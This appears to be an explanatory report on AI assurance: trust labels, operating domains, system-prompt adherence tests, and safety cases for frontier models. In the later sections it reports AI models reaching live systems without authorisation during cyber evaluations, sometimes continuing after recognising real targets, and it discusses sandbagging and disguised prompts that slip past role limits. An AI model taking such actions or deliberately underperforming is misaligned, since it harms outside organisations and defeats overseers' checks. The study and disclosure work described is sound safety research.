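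This is a small interview study, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. But it does show that people can forget or confuse a limit within two hours of hearing it twice, and a limit can't restrain people's trust if they don't remember it when they use the system. The confusion did no harm in this car because the Level 4 mode could only be switched on in the right traffic, so drivers didn't need to remember its domain. The Level 2 mode had no such protection, and several drivers were unsure who was in control when using it.

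### Certification labels for AI

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a real Swiss label, the Digital Trust Label, on 302 people representative of the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated both uses from 0 to 100, then learned about the label and rated them again as if the AI had earned it.

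| Use | Question | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Trust | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| High stakes | Willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes | Trust | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Low stakes | Willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, conventionally considered small to medium. They may be too high because everyone rated the unlabelled AI first and the labelled one second, which made it easy to guess what the researchers expected. There was also no group that gave two ratings without a label in between.

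The label covers 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability (which includes keeping the service running) and fair user interaction. In separate interviews with 12 people, 11 had roughly the right idea of what "security" covered, but only 2 did for "fair user interaction". Some interviewees noticed that the label didn't measure the AI's accuracy and worried that it could produce "blind trust". People who trusted a diagnostic AI more because of this label might be justified in trusting it with their data but not in trusting its diagnosis, and a single question about trust can't distinguish between these.

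de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing separate groups. Participants read about a fictional AI that screens job applications, with or without a label for "trustworthy AI". In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and intention to use it by 1.10 points. The third and largest had 846 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, and found a smaller rise in perceived competence of 0.77 points. That is probably the better estimate, although the researchers told the comparison group outright that its system had no certificate, which may have widened the gap. The effect was about the same for low-stakes uses, unlike in the Swiss survey.

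The second experiment is the most relevant to the choice between a grade and a longer statement. It showed 232 people either no label, a plain label, or a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The label with the list raised perceived competence by 0.55 points more than the plain label did. The added words increased trust even though they contained no test results or limits. A vendor who replaces a badge with a paragraph of principles could make overgeneralized trust worse.

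People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, although they had learned nothing bad about it. That could be reasonable if certificates were common and cheap, but a new product might lack one because nobody had assessed it yet.

Grades have similar effects. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light. Participants knew that the colour summarised seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, but not what a product had to do to earn green. The colours were assigned at random. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose with the grade, and the statistical evidence for an effect was very strong. People trusted unlabelled products about as much as yellow ones. Participants had reason to think somebody had assessed the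 products, but their answers show that a colour can affect trust even when no threshold for it has been published.

An earlier experiment by Pfeuffer compared a graphical label with a text label carrying the same grade for data security and privacy. The text label produced somewhat more trust overall, but people were willing to pay more for products with the graphical one. Trust rose with the grade in much the same way for both, so neither label was clearly better.

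### More trust or better-placed trust

Readers often extend a label to properties it doesn't cover. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers who saw it also expected better products.

Their own experiment tested two kinds of assurance, each with an explicit limit. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance, and another had a human adviser. A third group read that a well-known German testing body had certified the AI's standards and processes, but that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". A fourth read that a mathematical proof guaranteed the AI's correct functioning, but not its standards and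 processes.

Average trust in the AI was 3.16 out of 5 without assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. People with the proof did feel they understood the adviser better, rating their understanding 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 without assurance.

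The stated limits may have cancelled out the reassurance, or participants may have ignored both. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because no group saw the certificate without its limit. Participants also made only one investment decision, so the study couldn't detect whether they relied on the adviser for the right things. Nor do the results rule out a moderate effect on money. The 95% interval for the difference between the proof and no assurance, calculated from the published spread of the answers, runs from about €3,200 less to €11,900 more.

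*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring well-placed trust. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Each system had an accuracy score and a "data quality" score, which represented how well the system would generalise. Depending on their group, participants saw neither score, only the accuracy score, or both.

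With no scores, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. Seeing the accuracy score barely changed how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. The improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it shrank when bad systems dominated the market. A survey question about trust in AI might have missed this benefit, because it came from people shifting their trust to better systems.

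The researchers tested both scores together only in the market with the most bad systems. Participants there avoided the bad ones but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, which left them about 20% worse off than if they had delegated everything. So fuller information can prevent misplaced trust and still leave people underusing a good system. A hospital that got a carefully bounded claim and then refused to use the tool even on adult wards would make the same mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether naming the conditions would help, since both scores described a whole system.

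### A warning that stays on the screen

Keeping a limit in view might stop people from forgetting it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own life, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw that warning plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being. The banners stayed above the chat throughout.

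The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The warning about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11, and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But it had little effect on the judgements the chatbot was distorting. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. Their willingness to repair the relationship rose by 0.06, with an interval that also included zero.

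These intervals don't rule out a small benefit, because both extend slightly past 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. If they had asked only about trust, they would have judged the warning a modest success, because people rated the chatbot lower. But the chatbot still influenced them. Keeping a limit visible may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, at least for advice that flatters the reader. A warning such as "not tested on children's wards" might work better, because a doctor can check it against the patient's age without having to doubt their own judgement.

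### Professional readers

Nearly all of these participants were ordinary drivers or members of the public. Professional users may do better, but the evidence is mixed. Erlei and colleagues cite one study in which endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgement rationally, and another in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI's predictions were certain but failed to adjust for uncertain ones. If the radiology result is general, the intended readers of a claim may not take account of a confidence figure attached to it.

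Buying a product is also a different task from using it. A hospital's procurement officer can request the full report and ask the vendor about children's wards. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, worried that technical metrics would overwhelm or bore end users. Their concern is a reason to write differently for different readers, but interviews can't show which format leads a buyer to the right product.

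None of the experiments above tested buyers, regulators or auditors. Regulators and auditors should be the most careful readers because they are supposed to examine the evidence, but the Nimrod's independent adviser did not examine it.

### A trial of grades against bounded claims

None of these studies directly compared a single grade with a scoped statement of the same evidence either, though such a trial may exist elsewhere. One would be fairly easy to run with the invented discharge-letter product.

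Researchers would randomly divide doctors into two groups. One would see "Assurance grade: A". The other would see that at most one draft in 1,000 from version 4.1 contains a serious error when the patient is on an adult ward and stays no more than two weeks. Each doctor would then handle 20 drafts, half from the tested conditions and half from children's wards or very long stays. Every draft would show the patient's ward and length of stay. The doctor could sign each draft immediately or check it against the notes.

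Suppose doctors lose one point for each check, which always finds any serious error, and 100 points for each serious error they miss. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious error is above 1%. That chance is at most 0.1% inside the tested conditions, so doctors should sign without checking. It is 5% outside those conditions, so they should check. Neither group would learn the 5% figure, because the tests didn't cover those patients.

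The main measure would be the share of drafts that doctors sign without checking when the tested conditions apply, minus the share when they don't. The table shows some invented results, with the expected number of points lost per doctor.

| Invented result | Signed inside | Signed outside | Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 80% | 70% | 10 | 40.8 |
| Claim, if it only makes doctors cautious | 50% | 40% | 10 | 31.5 |
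| Claim, if it places trust better | 80% | 30% | 50 | 24.8 |

In the second row, the claim lowers doctors' trust in all the drafts. This still saves points because missed errors lose so many, but the doctors waste effort checking good drafts and are no better at telling which drafts need checking. Only the third row would show that the claim's stated scope had helped them tell the difference.

If the gap varied between doctors with a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 10-point difference between the groups with 80% power would take

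*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/10)² ≈ 141

doctors in each group. That is fewer people in total than took part in the Swiss label survey, although doctors are harder to recruit.

Adding groups to the experiment could show why a claim fails. Some doctors would read the claim once, a week before the task, and others would see it beside every draft. At the end, all of them would state its limits from memory. This would separate doctors who forgot the limit on the children's ward from those who remembered it and signed anyway, as people in effect did with the chatbot's banner. Another group could use software that can't draft letters outside the limits, just as the Level 4 mode in California would not switch on outside its own.

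To also test the grade fairly, the researchers should give the group shown the grade a link to the full report and record who opens it. Another group should see the grade and the claim together.

Buyers and auditors would need different tasks. Procurement staff could choose a product for a hospital with a children's ward, where only some vendors' evidence covers children. They should have a long shortlist and little time, because a grade ought to be most useful in those conditions. The researchers would count how many chose a product whose evidence covered children or asked for the missing evidence. Auditors could review a file with one serious hazard still open, like the Nimrod's, and decide whether to sign it off.

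## Operating domains and safety cases for general-purpose models

Assessors can run a trial of the discharge-letter product because they know what it is for. The general-purpose model inside it is harder to assess because its developer may sell it to hospitals, banks and schools. To make a bounded claim about the model, an assessor can limit the uses that the claim covers, as an operational design domain (ODD) does for a car. Alternatively, the assessor can pick one kind of harm and argue that the model isn't capable of causing it, whatever people use the model for.

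### An ODD for each use

Khlaaf's 2023 paper, which warned against borrowing safety terms loosely, also proposed that AI systems in general should have operational design domains (ODDs). It argues that most AI audits measure general properties without considering where the system will operate. For a model that people can use for almost anything, this makes assessment intractable, because each application has its own hazards and nobody can examine every application. It also leaves deployers unable to tell when the system is outside the conditions in which it works.

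Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where a regulator issues a type certificate for a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator certifies "generic" vehicles for every purpose, and Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to start by evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks. The analogy is weakened by the fact that one model can be part of thousands of products that its developer never sees. But regulators also certify engines separately from the airplanes that use them. A model developer could similarly publish evidence about the model, with its limits, for each deployer to use in its own assessment.

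Khlaaf's version of an ODD has five categories. The right-hand column applies them to the invented letter-drafting product.

| Category | What the assessor records | Discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, from a list of 17 | Human health: letters for adult wards |
| Users | Everyone involved, including people whose data trained the model | Ward doctors, patients, family doctors |
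| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard arises | The ward notes that the model reads |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might treat worse | Age, disability, language |
| Assets | What somebody could lose | Patient records, staff time |

Under "users", the assessor also has to specify the role of any human reviewer. Khlaaf borrows a list of nine roles, including correcting errors, being accountable and simply being a "warm body". A hospital that says "a doctor signs every letter" could mean any of these, but only correcting errors would lower the error rate.

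The application and the users are operating conditions, like the roads and weather in a driving ODD. Protected characteristics and assets instead describe who or what could be harmed. They help an assessor search for hazards, but they don't limit where anyone uses the system.

Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all the categories and consider how they interact. Even for a single application, and counting only the top level of each list, there are 8 kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset:

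8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations

No team will study them all in detail, so a reader of the assessment needs to know which ones the team examined.

The assessor then gives each hazard a severity from 1 to 4 and a frequency from A to E. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. When a doctor uses it on darker skin, it is more likely to miss a cancer. Khlaaf rates this 2B, meaning "critical" and "probable". The assessor records a remedy, rates the hazard again, and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains. The worst severity on this scale is 1, whereas the worst rating on Srivastava's 1-to-4 scale for consequences is 4.

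The frequency letter is the least reliable part of the rating. Khlaaf says estimating how often an AI system will fail is an open problem and leaves it to later work. Without test data from the specific application, a "B" reflects only the opinion of whoever assigned it.

Khlaaf's proposal is still a clear improvement on a general audit, because it requires a new risk assessment for each intended use. A vendor that moved the letter-drafting model into a children's hospital couldn't just rely on the old assessment. Deployers would have to do most of this work, though, and a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't inspect its training data.

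### Micro-ODDs

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, similarly argue that an assessor can work out the hazards of a specific product from its function and setting, but the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on everything people might do with it. They add that a general-purpose model should have stronger assurance than any single product because it will face more demands, even though assuring it is harder.

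Their preferred solution is to trust the AI as little as possible. Engineers pair the AI with a simpler component, called a guard, that can override it when necessary. The guard is conventionally engineered, so they can assure it with traditional methods. However, a single crude guard will interfere too often, for example by braking hard for a harmless object.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In city traffic, a car could rely on forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it would do better to look further ahead with cameras and adjust its speed. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the right guard. The detector needs assurance too, but they think its job may be simple enough not to need AI.

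The idea could work for parts of the letter-drafting product. Ordinary software could compare every drug and dose in a letter with the prescription record and, for patients who had planned surgery, check that the letter names the right operation. But no simple program can judge whether a letter fairly summarises a difficult conversation with the patient's family. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard often needs machine learning to understand the situation, which makes the guard hard to assure as well.

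### Deriving the domain from data

Experts usually write an ODD in advance, which is difficult when conditions interact in complicated ways. The German Aerospace Center's *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* presents a way to derive one from records of past operation. The method treats each recorded state, such as a combination of speeds and altitudes, as a point. A new state gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each point, and the method combines these scores as

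*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *α*ₙ)

If a new state scores 0.6 for one recorded point, 0.5 for another and almost zero for the rest, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state is inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold. The researchers use held-out records to set this threshold so that the domain wrongly excludes only a chosen share of normal operation.

They tested the method on two parts of a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, for which they already knew the true domain. Over 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside that domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of normal operation, it accepted only 59% of the states inside the true domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The recorded data included no states from large areas of the true domain, so the method left those areas out.

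Leaving out conditions the system has not operated in is a cautious mistake. The method can make a more dangerous one where data is plentiful, because it identifies common operating conditions, which may not be safe. If a hospital's weekend notes were always poor, thousands of weekend letters would place those conditions well inside the domain. The researchers accept this limitation and describe their result as one piece of evidence for a safety case.

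The method also needs numerical inputs, such as a patient's age or length of stay, so it can't directly use the meaning of a doctor's note. A language model could convert the note into numbers, but it would be a learned component that needs its own assurance. The researchers left learned detectors out of their method for this reason, noting that such a detector "would itself require another ODD".

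### Uses that nobody has listed

The main objection to an ODD for a general-purpose model is that developers sell these models for uses nobody has listed. Khlaaf's 17 applications include "Productivity and Education", which could cover most office work. A longer list would be more precise, but users would still invent new tasks faster than assessors could add them.

The limits of an operating domain are also harder to define for language than for driving. A sensor can detect snow, and people mostly agree on what counts as a freeway, but it is much less clear when a conversation has left the topic of discharge letters. A doctor might ask the product to translate a letter, then to explain a drug interaction mentioned in it, then to suggest a different drug. Each request is close to the one before, but the last is a request for a treatment decision.

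This objection rules out a complete ODD for a general model, but it applies much less to ODDs for products built on one, because the product's maker can restrict the inputs. The letter-drafting product could have only a button that produces a draft from the notes, with no chat box. The developer of an open-ended chatbot could list the uses for which it has evidence and describe every other use as untested. That would be honest, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the chatbot for something else.

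### Declared and enforced limits

A declared limit is a statement of where people should use a system, such as "adult wards only" in the manual. It works if people read, remember and obey it, and the driving experiments showed how easily people forget. An enforced limit is a mechanism that prevents use outside the domain. For example, the hospital's software could check the ward code before calling the model and block a child's notes from being sent.

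In many AI products, the company gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that describe its role and tell it to refuse anything else. This limit holds only if the model follows the instructions, though a buyer may mistake it for an enforced one.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well models answer questions that fall within an assigned role and refuse those that don't. They wrote system prompts for 21 roles, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, each listing permitted and forbidden behaviour. For every role they had 50 questions that the model should answer and 3,351 general-knowledge exam questions that it should refuse. They then used a language model to rewrite each exam question so that it appeared to belong to the role but kept the same answer. They tested 20 open-weight models (which anyone can download) in English, Chinese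 and Hindi, and six closed models in English.

The table shows some of the English results, in percent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates.

| Model | Accepts proper questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
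| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Two of the closed models stayed in their roles almost all the time, so a system prompt can be a fairly strong limit. But its strength depends heavily on the model, and a company that switches to a cheaper one may lose the limit even if it keeps the same prompt. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers don't describe current ones.

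Models with similar overall scores can fail in different ways. Mistral and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both scored about 80, but Mistral turned away more than a quarter of the people it was supposed to help, while Flash-Lite answered nearly two thirds of the disguised questions. A bank worried about misuse and a clinic worried about turning patients away should choose differently, but neither can make that choice from the overall score.

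Small changes in the conditions also had large effects. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 29% of disguised questions in English but 62% in Hindi. Letting a model reason before answering lowered the refusal rate for these questions from 17% to 4% in one Qwen model and raised it from 24% to 93% in another. A claim that a model "stays on topic" therefore needs to specify the language and reasoning setting as well as the model version.

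Whether a model refuses a question can also depend on the earlier conversation. In the role of an HR helper, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions at first, but after it answered one, it refused only 3% of the next ones. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would not detect this drop.

Lei and colleagues found that a short reminder after each question could help. Telling Llama-3.3 to focus on its system prompt raised its refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of proper ones. The same reminder made Flash-Lite refuse 94% of disguised questions but cut its acceptance of proper ones from 97% to 57%. Because the effect varies, a developer would have to repeat the test for each model.

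How much these failures matter is debatable. The exam questions were harmless, and when a bank's chatbot answers a chemistry question, the main harm is the money the bank spends on the answer. Lei and colleagues see such answers as a sign that the company has lost control of the model and that more important rules might fail too. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A model could break its rules on harmless questions and still refuse dangerous ones. The results do show that a system prompt forbidding something is poor evidence that the model won't do it.

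### An inability argument, step by step

An ODD also does nothing to stop people who want to cause harm, since an attacker has no reason to stay within the intended use. For this kind of risk, researchers instead limit the claim to one harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe under specific constraints, which an ODD supports, from claims based on the system's capabilities. An inability argument supports a capability-based claim by reasoning that a model couldn't do a certain kind of harm even without safeguards.

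*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues as early work on safety cases for the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues borrowed the idea from older industries, and the UK's AI Security Institute then made safety cases a research programme.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked with the Institute to develop one such argument, in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, about the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The table follows their example from the top claim down.

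| Step | Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | The steps below, plus monitoring for new kinds of attack | A new kind of attack does damage before anyone can respond |
| Risk model | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure | Expert analysis of who might attack what, and how | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
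| Proxy tasks | The model's scores on security exercises stay below the thresholds for that level | Trials with people of known skill, and expert opinion | Testers choose exercises that the model does badly |
| Evaluation | The model stays below the thresholds in each test set-up | Test results and independent reviews | Someone runs or interprets a test wrongly |
| Full ability | The testers drew out as much ability as the risk model requires | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

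A risk model here is a combination of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. Developers are supposed to test at least the easiest risk models, on the theory that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. This theory may be less reliable for AI than for people, because an AI model's abilities can be uneven.

Testers use proxy tasks because they cannot ethically test a model on a real power station. In each task, the solver has to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system, so a computer can mark the result. To set the thresholds, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks without the model. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers may not be as motivated as real attackers.

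The final step is the most fragile. A test shows that a model can do at least as much as it did during the test, but the safety case needs an upper limit on what it can do. Suppose apprentices solve 30% of the exercises and the model solves 12%. The argument then works only if no attacker could get the model to solve more than 2.5 times as many exercises as it did for the testers. Running more exercises would make the 12% estimate more precise, but it would not show how much better an attacker could make the model perform.

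Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers to keep improving their prompts and tools, and to train the model further on the task, until the gains level off. They also recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin for attackers who do better than the testers. In 2024 they treated sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, as hypothetical, and suggested that extra training would usually expose it.

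Measured against the seven parts of a bounded claim, the template is very specific about attackers and fairly specific about conditions, since it distinguishes models that run on a company's servers from models that anyone can download. It includes a plan for revising the argument when new threats appear, but no fixed expiry date. It is weakest on the threshold and confidence. The top claim uses the word "unacceptable" without a number, because Goemans and colleagues thought a number would suggest more rigour than the field had. They also treat each claim as true or false, although they suggest adding probabilities later.

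An inability argument covers uses that nobody has listed, which an ODD can't do, but it no longer holds once the model becomes capable. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the UK institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company. According to the institute, the best models two years earlier could barely do beginners' tasks. A developer can still argue inability for a weaker model or a different kind of harm, but it would be hard to argue that a model like this one couldn't help a non-expert carry out a cyberattack.

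Goemans and colleagues list two alternatives. A developer can argue that safeguards stop the model from doing harm, or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. Both arguments are harder to support than an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the safeguards work or that the model will keep behaving well in new situations.

### What the templates leave out

Safety engineers at the University of York think these templates use the term "safety case" but follow too little of the established practice. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader approach for both narrow and general-purpose AI. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers issues such as privacy and equity alongside safety. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument.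 A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as considering context and putting the most effort into the largest risks.

The whole-system approach is a useful correction to a safety case that covers only the model. A hospital's patients depend on the model, the software around it, the doctors' workload and the family doctor who reads the letter. But a wider argument contains more claims that could be false.

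One of the more specific criticisms from Feakins and colleagues is that the templates concentrate on the decision to deploy. The templates rely on testers having found no serious problem in a finished model, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. The equivalent evidence for an AI model would include what the developer removed from the training data and why it chose its training method.

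Another criticism concerns the threshold for a hazard. Clymer and colleagues limited their work to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals counts as a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that size, and who decides. A safety engineer would record the hazard first, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.

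They also found a gap in the cyber template, where no argument connects the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack to the evidence for it. The evidence consists of monitoring and plans for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. This could show that the developer would notice a new attack and respond, but not that there is no risk of one. Writing down the missing argument would probably have exposed the mismatch.

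Some of this is a little unfair to Goemans and colleagues, who said that a complete safety case for such a model did not seem feasible at the time and that their template was only part of a future safety case. They also listed the danger of an attack outpacing the monitoring. But the criticism of the missing argument applies even to a partial template.

Feakins and colleagues give their own example in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Beneath it are two hazardous events: the model deceives its developers about its goals, or it helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each, the argument covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. It therefore includes the earlier decisions that the cyber template omits, but the top goal doesn't specify a version, a setting or a period, and two hazards are far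 too few to support it. The evidence also comes from published research by different groups, so the argument hasn't been shown to hold for any actual system.

### The July 2026 evaluation incidents

Two disclosures in July 2026 gave practical support to the view that a safety case should cover more than deployment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

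Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to outside systems, affecting three organisations. The models were doing security exercises like those in the cyber template. Their instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the environment.

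OpenAI's models got through a barrier that was supposed to contain them, while Anthropic had declared a limit that nobody was enforcing. A manager who read "the test environment is isolated" in a safety case could not have told either situation from one where the environment was actually isolated.

Anthropic had turned off the protections that its public models have so that it could measure what the models could do without them, which is normal for an inability argument. With those protections off, other people's safety depended mostly on the isolation of the test environment. Anthropic says that such tests are safe only if the environment is properly contained.

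The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. It was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluator. The models were clearly considering whether they were in a test, which a model must do to underperform on purpose, but Anthropic reported no deliberate underperformance in these runs.

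Anthropic describes what happened as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is a reasonable reading of an open connection, though Anthropic has an interest in it. It fits less well with the runs in which a model continued after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions. Sealing the environment better would not have solved this problem, because the test depended on the model using its access properly.

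The incidents were also rare enough for ordinary spot checks to miss. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a review of 3,000 randomly chosen runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of them. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't start looking until 23 July. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

Testing the boundary itself would have been much easier. A technician who tried to reach the internet from the test machines could have found the open connection in minutes. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand as one measure that could have prevented the incidents. A barrier with an unknown flaw, like OpenAI's, might pass such a check, so testers also need to monitor the network while the models are running.

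In Goal Structuring Notation, "the environment has no internet access" could easily appear as an assumption, which by definition needs no evidence. After July 2026, it should be a goal supported by its own evidence. So should the claim that the hospital's software refuses to draft letters for children. Testing the access controls at launch shows that the limit worked that day, but a later update could remove it. The hospital could send the software a made-up record of a child every night and alert someone if it drafts a letter.

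## Anthropic's change from AI Safety Levels to argued claims

Anthropic has used both system ratings and bounded claims to describe the safety of its models. In September 2023 it published the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk built around numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Since February 2026 it has instead used the policy to ask developers of future models to make "a strong argument" that each kind of catastrophic risk is contained. The changelog in the current version, 3.4 (2026), records most of the changes between these two approaches.

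### How the levels shrank

In version 1.0, an ASL could describe either a model or its safeguards, so "ASL-3" could mean that a model was dangerous or that its protections were strong. In October 2024, version 2.0 removed this ambiguity by using the term only for safeguards. It described danger separately with "capability thresholds", which are abilities that would require stronger safeguards if a model had them.

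| Version | Date | What an ASL described | How Anthropic would judge a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Models and safeguards | Tests specified in advance |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Safeguards | A case that the model is far enough below each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Safeguards | The same, with more thresholds |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Safeguards already in use | An argument about each kind of risk, in regular reports |

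Version 2.0 also dropped the tests specified in advance, partly because Anthropic had trouble following its own rules. Anthropic (2026) lists the first year's lapses in its notes on the policy's history. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

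Anthropic also changed what one of the original thresholds triggered. Version 1.0 would have required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. By 2024 Anthropic thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards, so it made the threshold a prompt for further testing.

Version 2.1 gave a more basic reason for moving away from levels: capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model could be a capable biology tutor and a poor AI researcher, so no single number would describe it well. Anthropic therefore dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below.

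Argued claims were in use by around that time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was a very low, though "not fully negligible", risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the argument also covered future models, but only within a specified scope.

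By February 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out a crossing took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later. According to Appendix B of the current policy, a fixed list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", so the levels now describe only the safeguards on existing models.

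### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, from using a model to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. The protections include classifiers, separate AI models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers and restricts access to the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model themselves.

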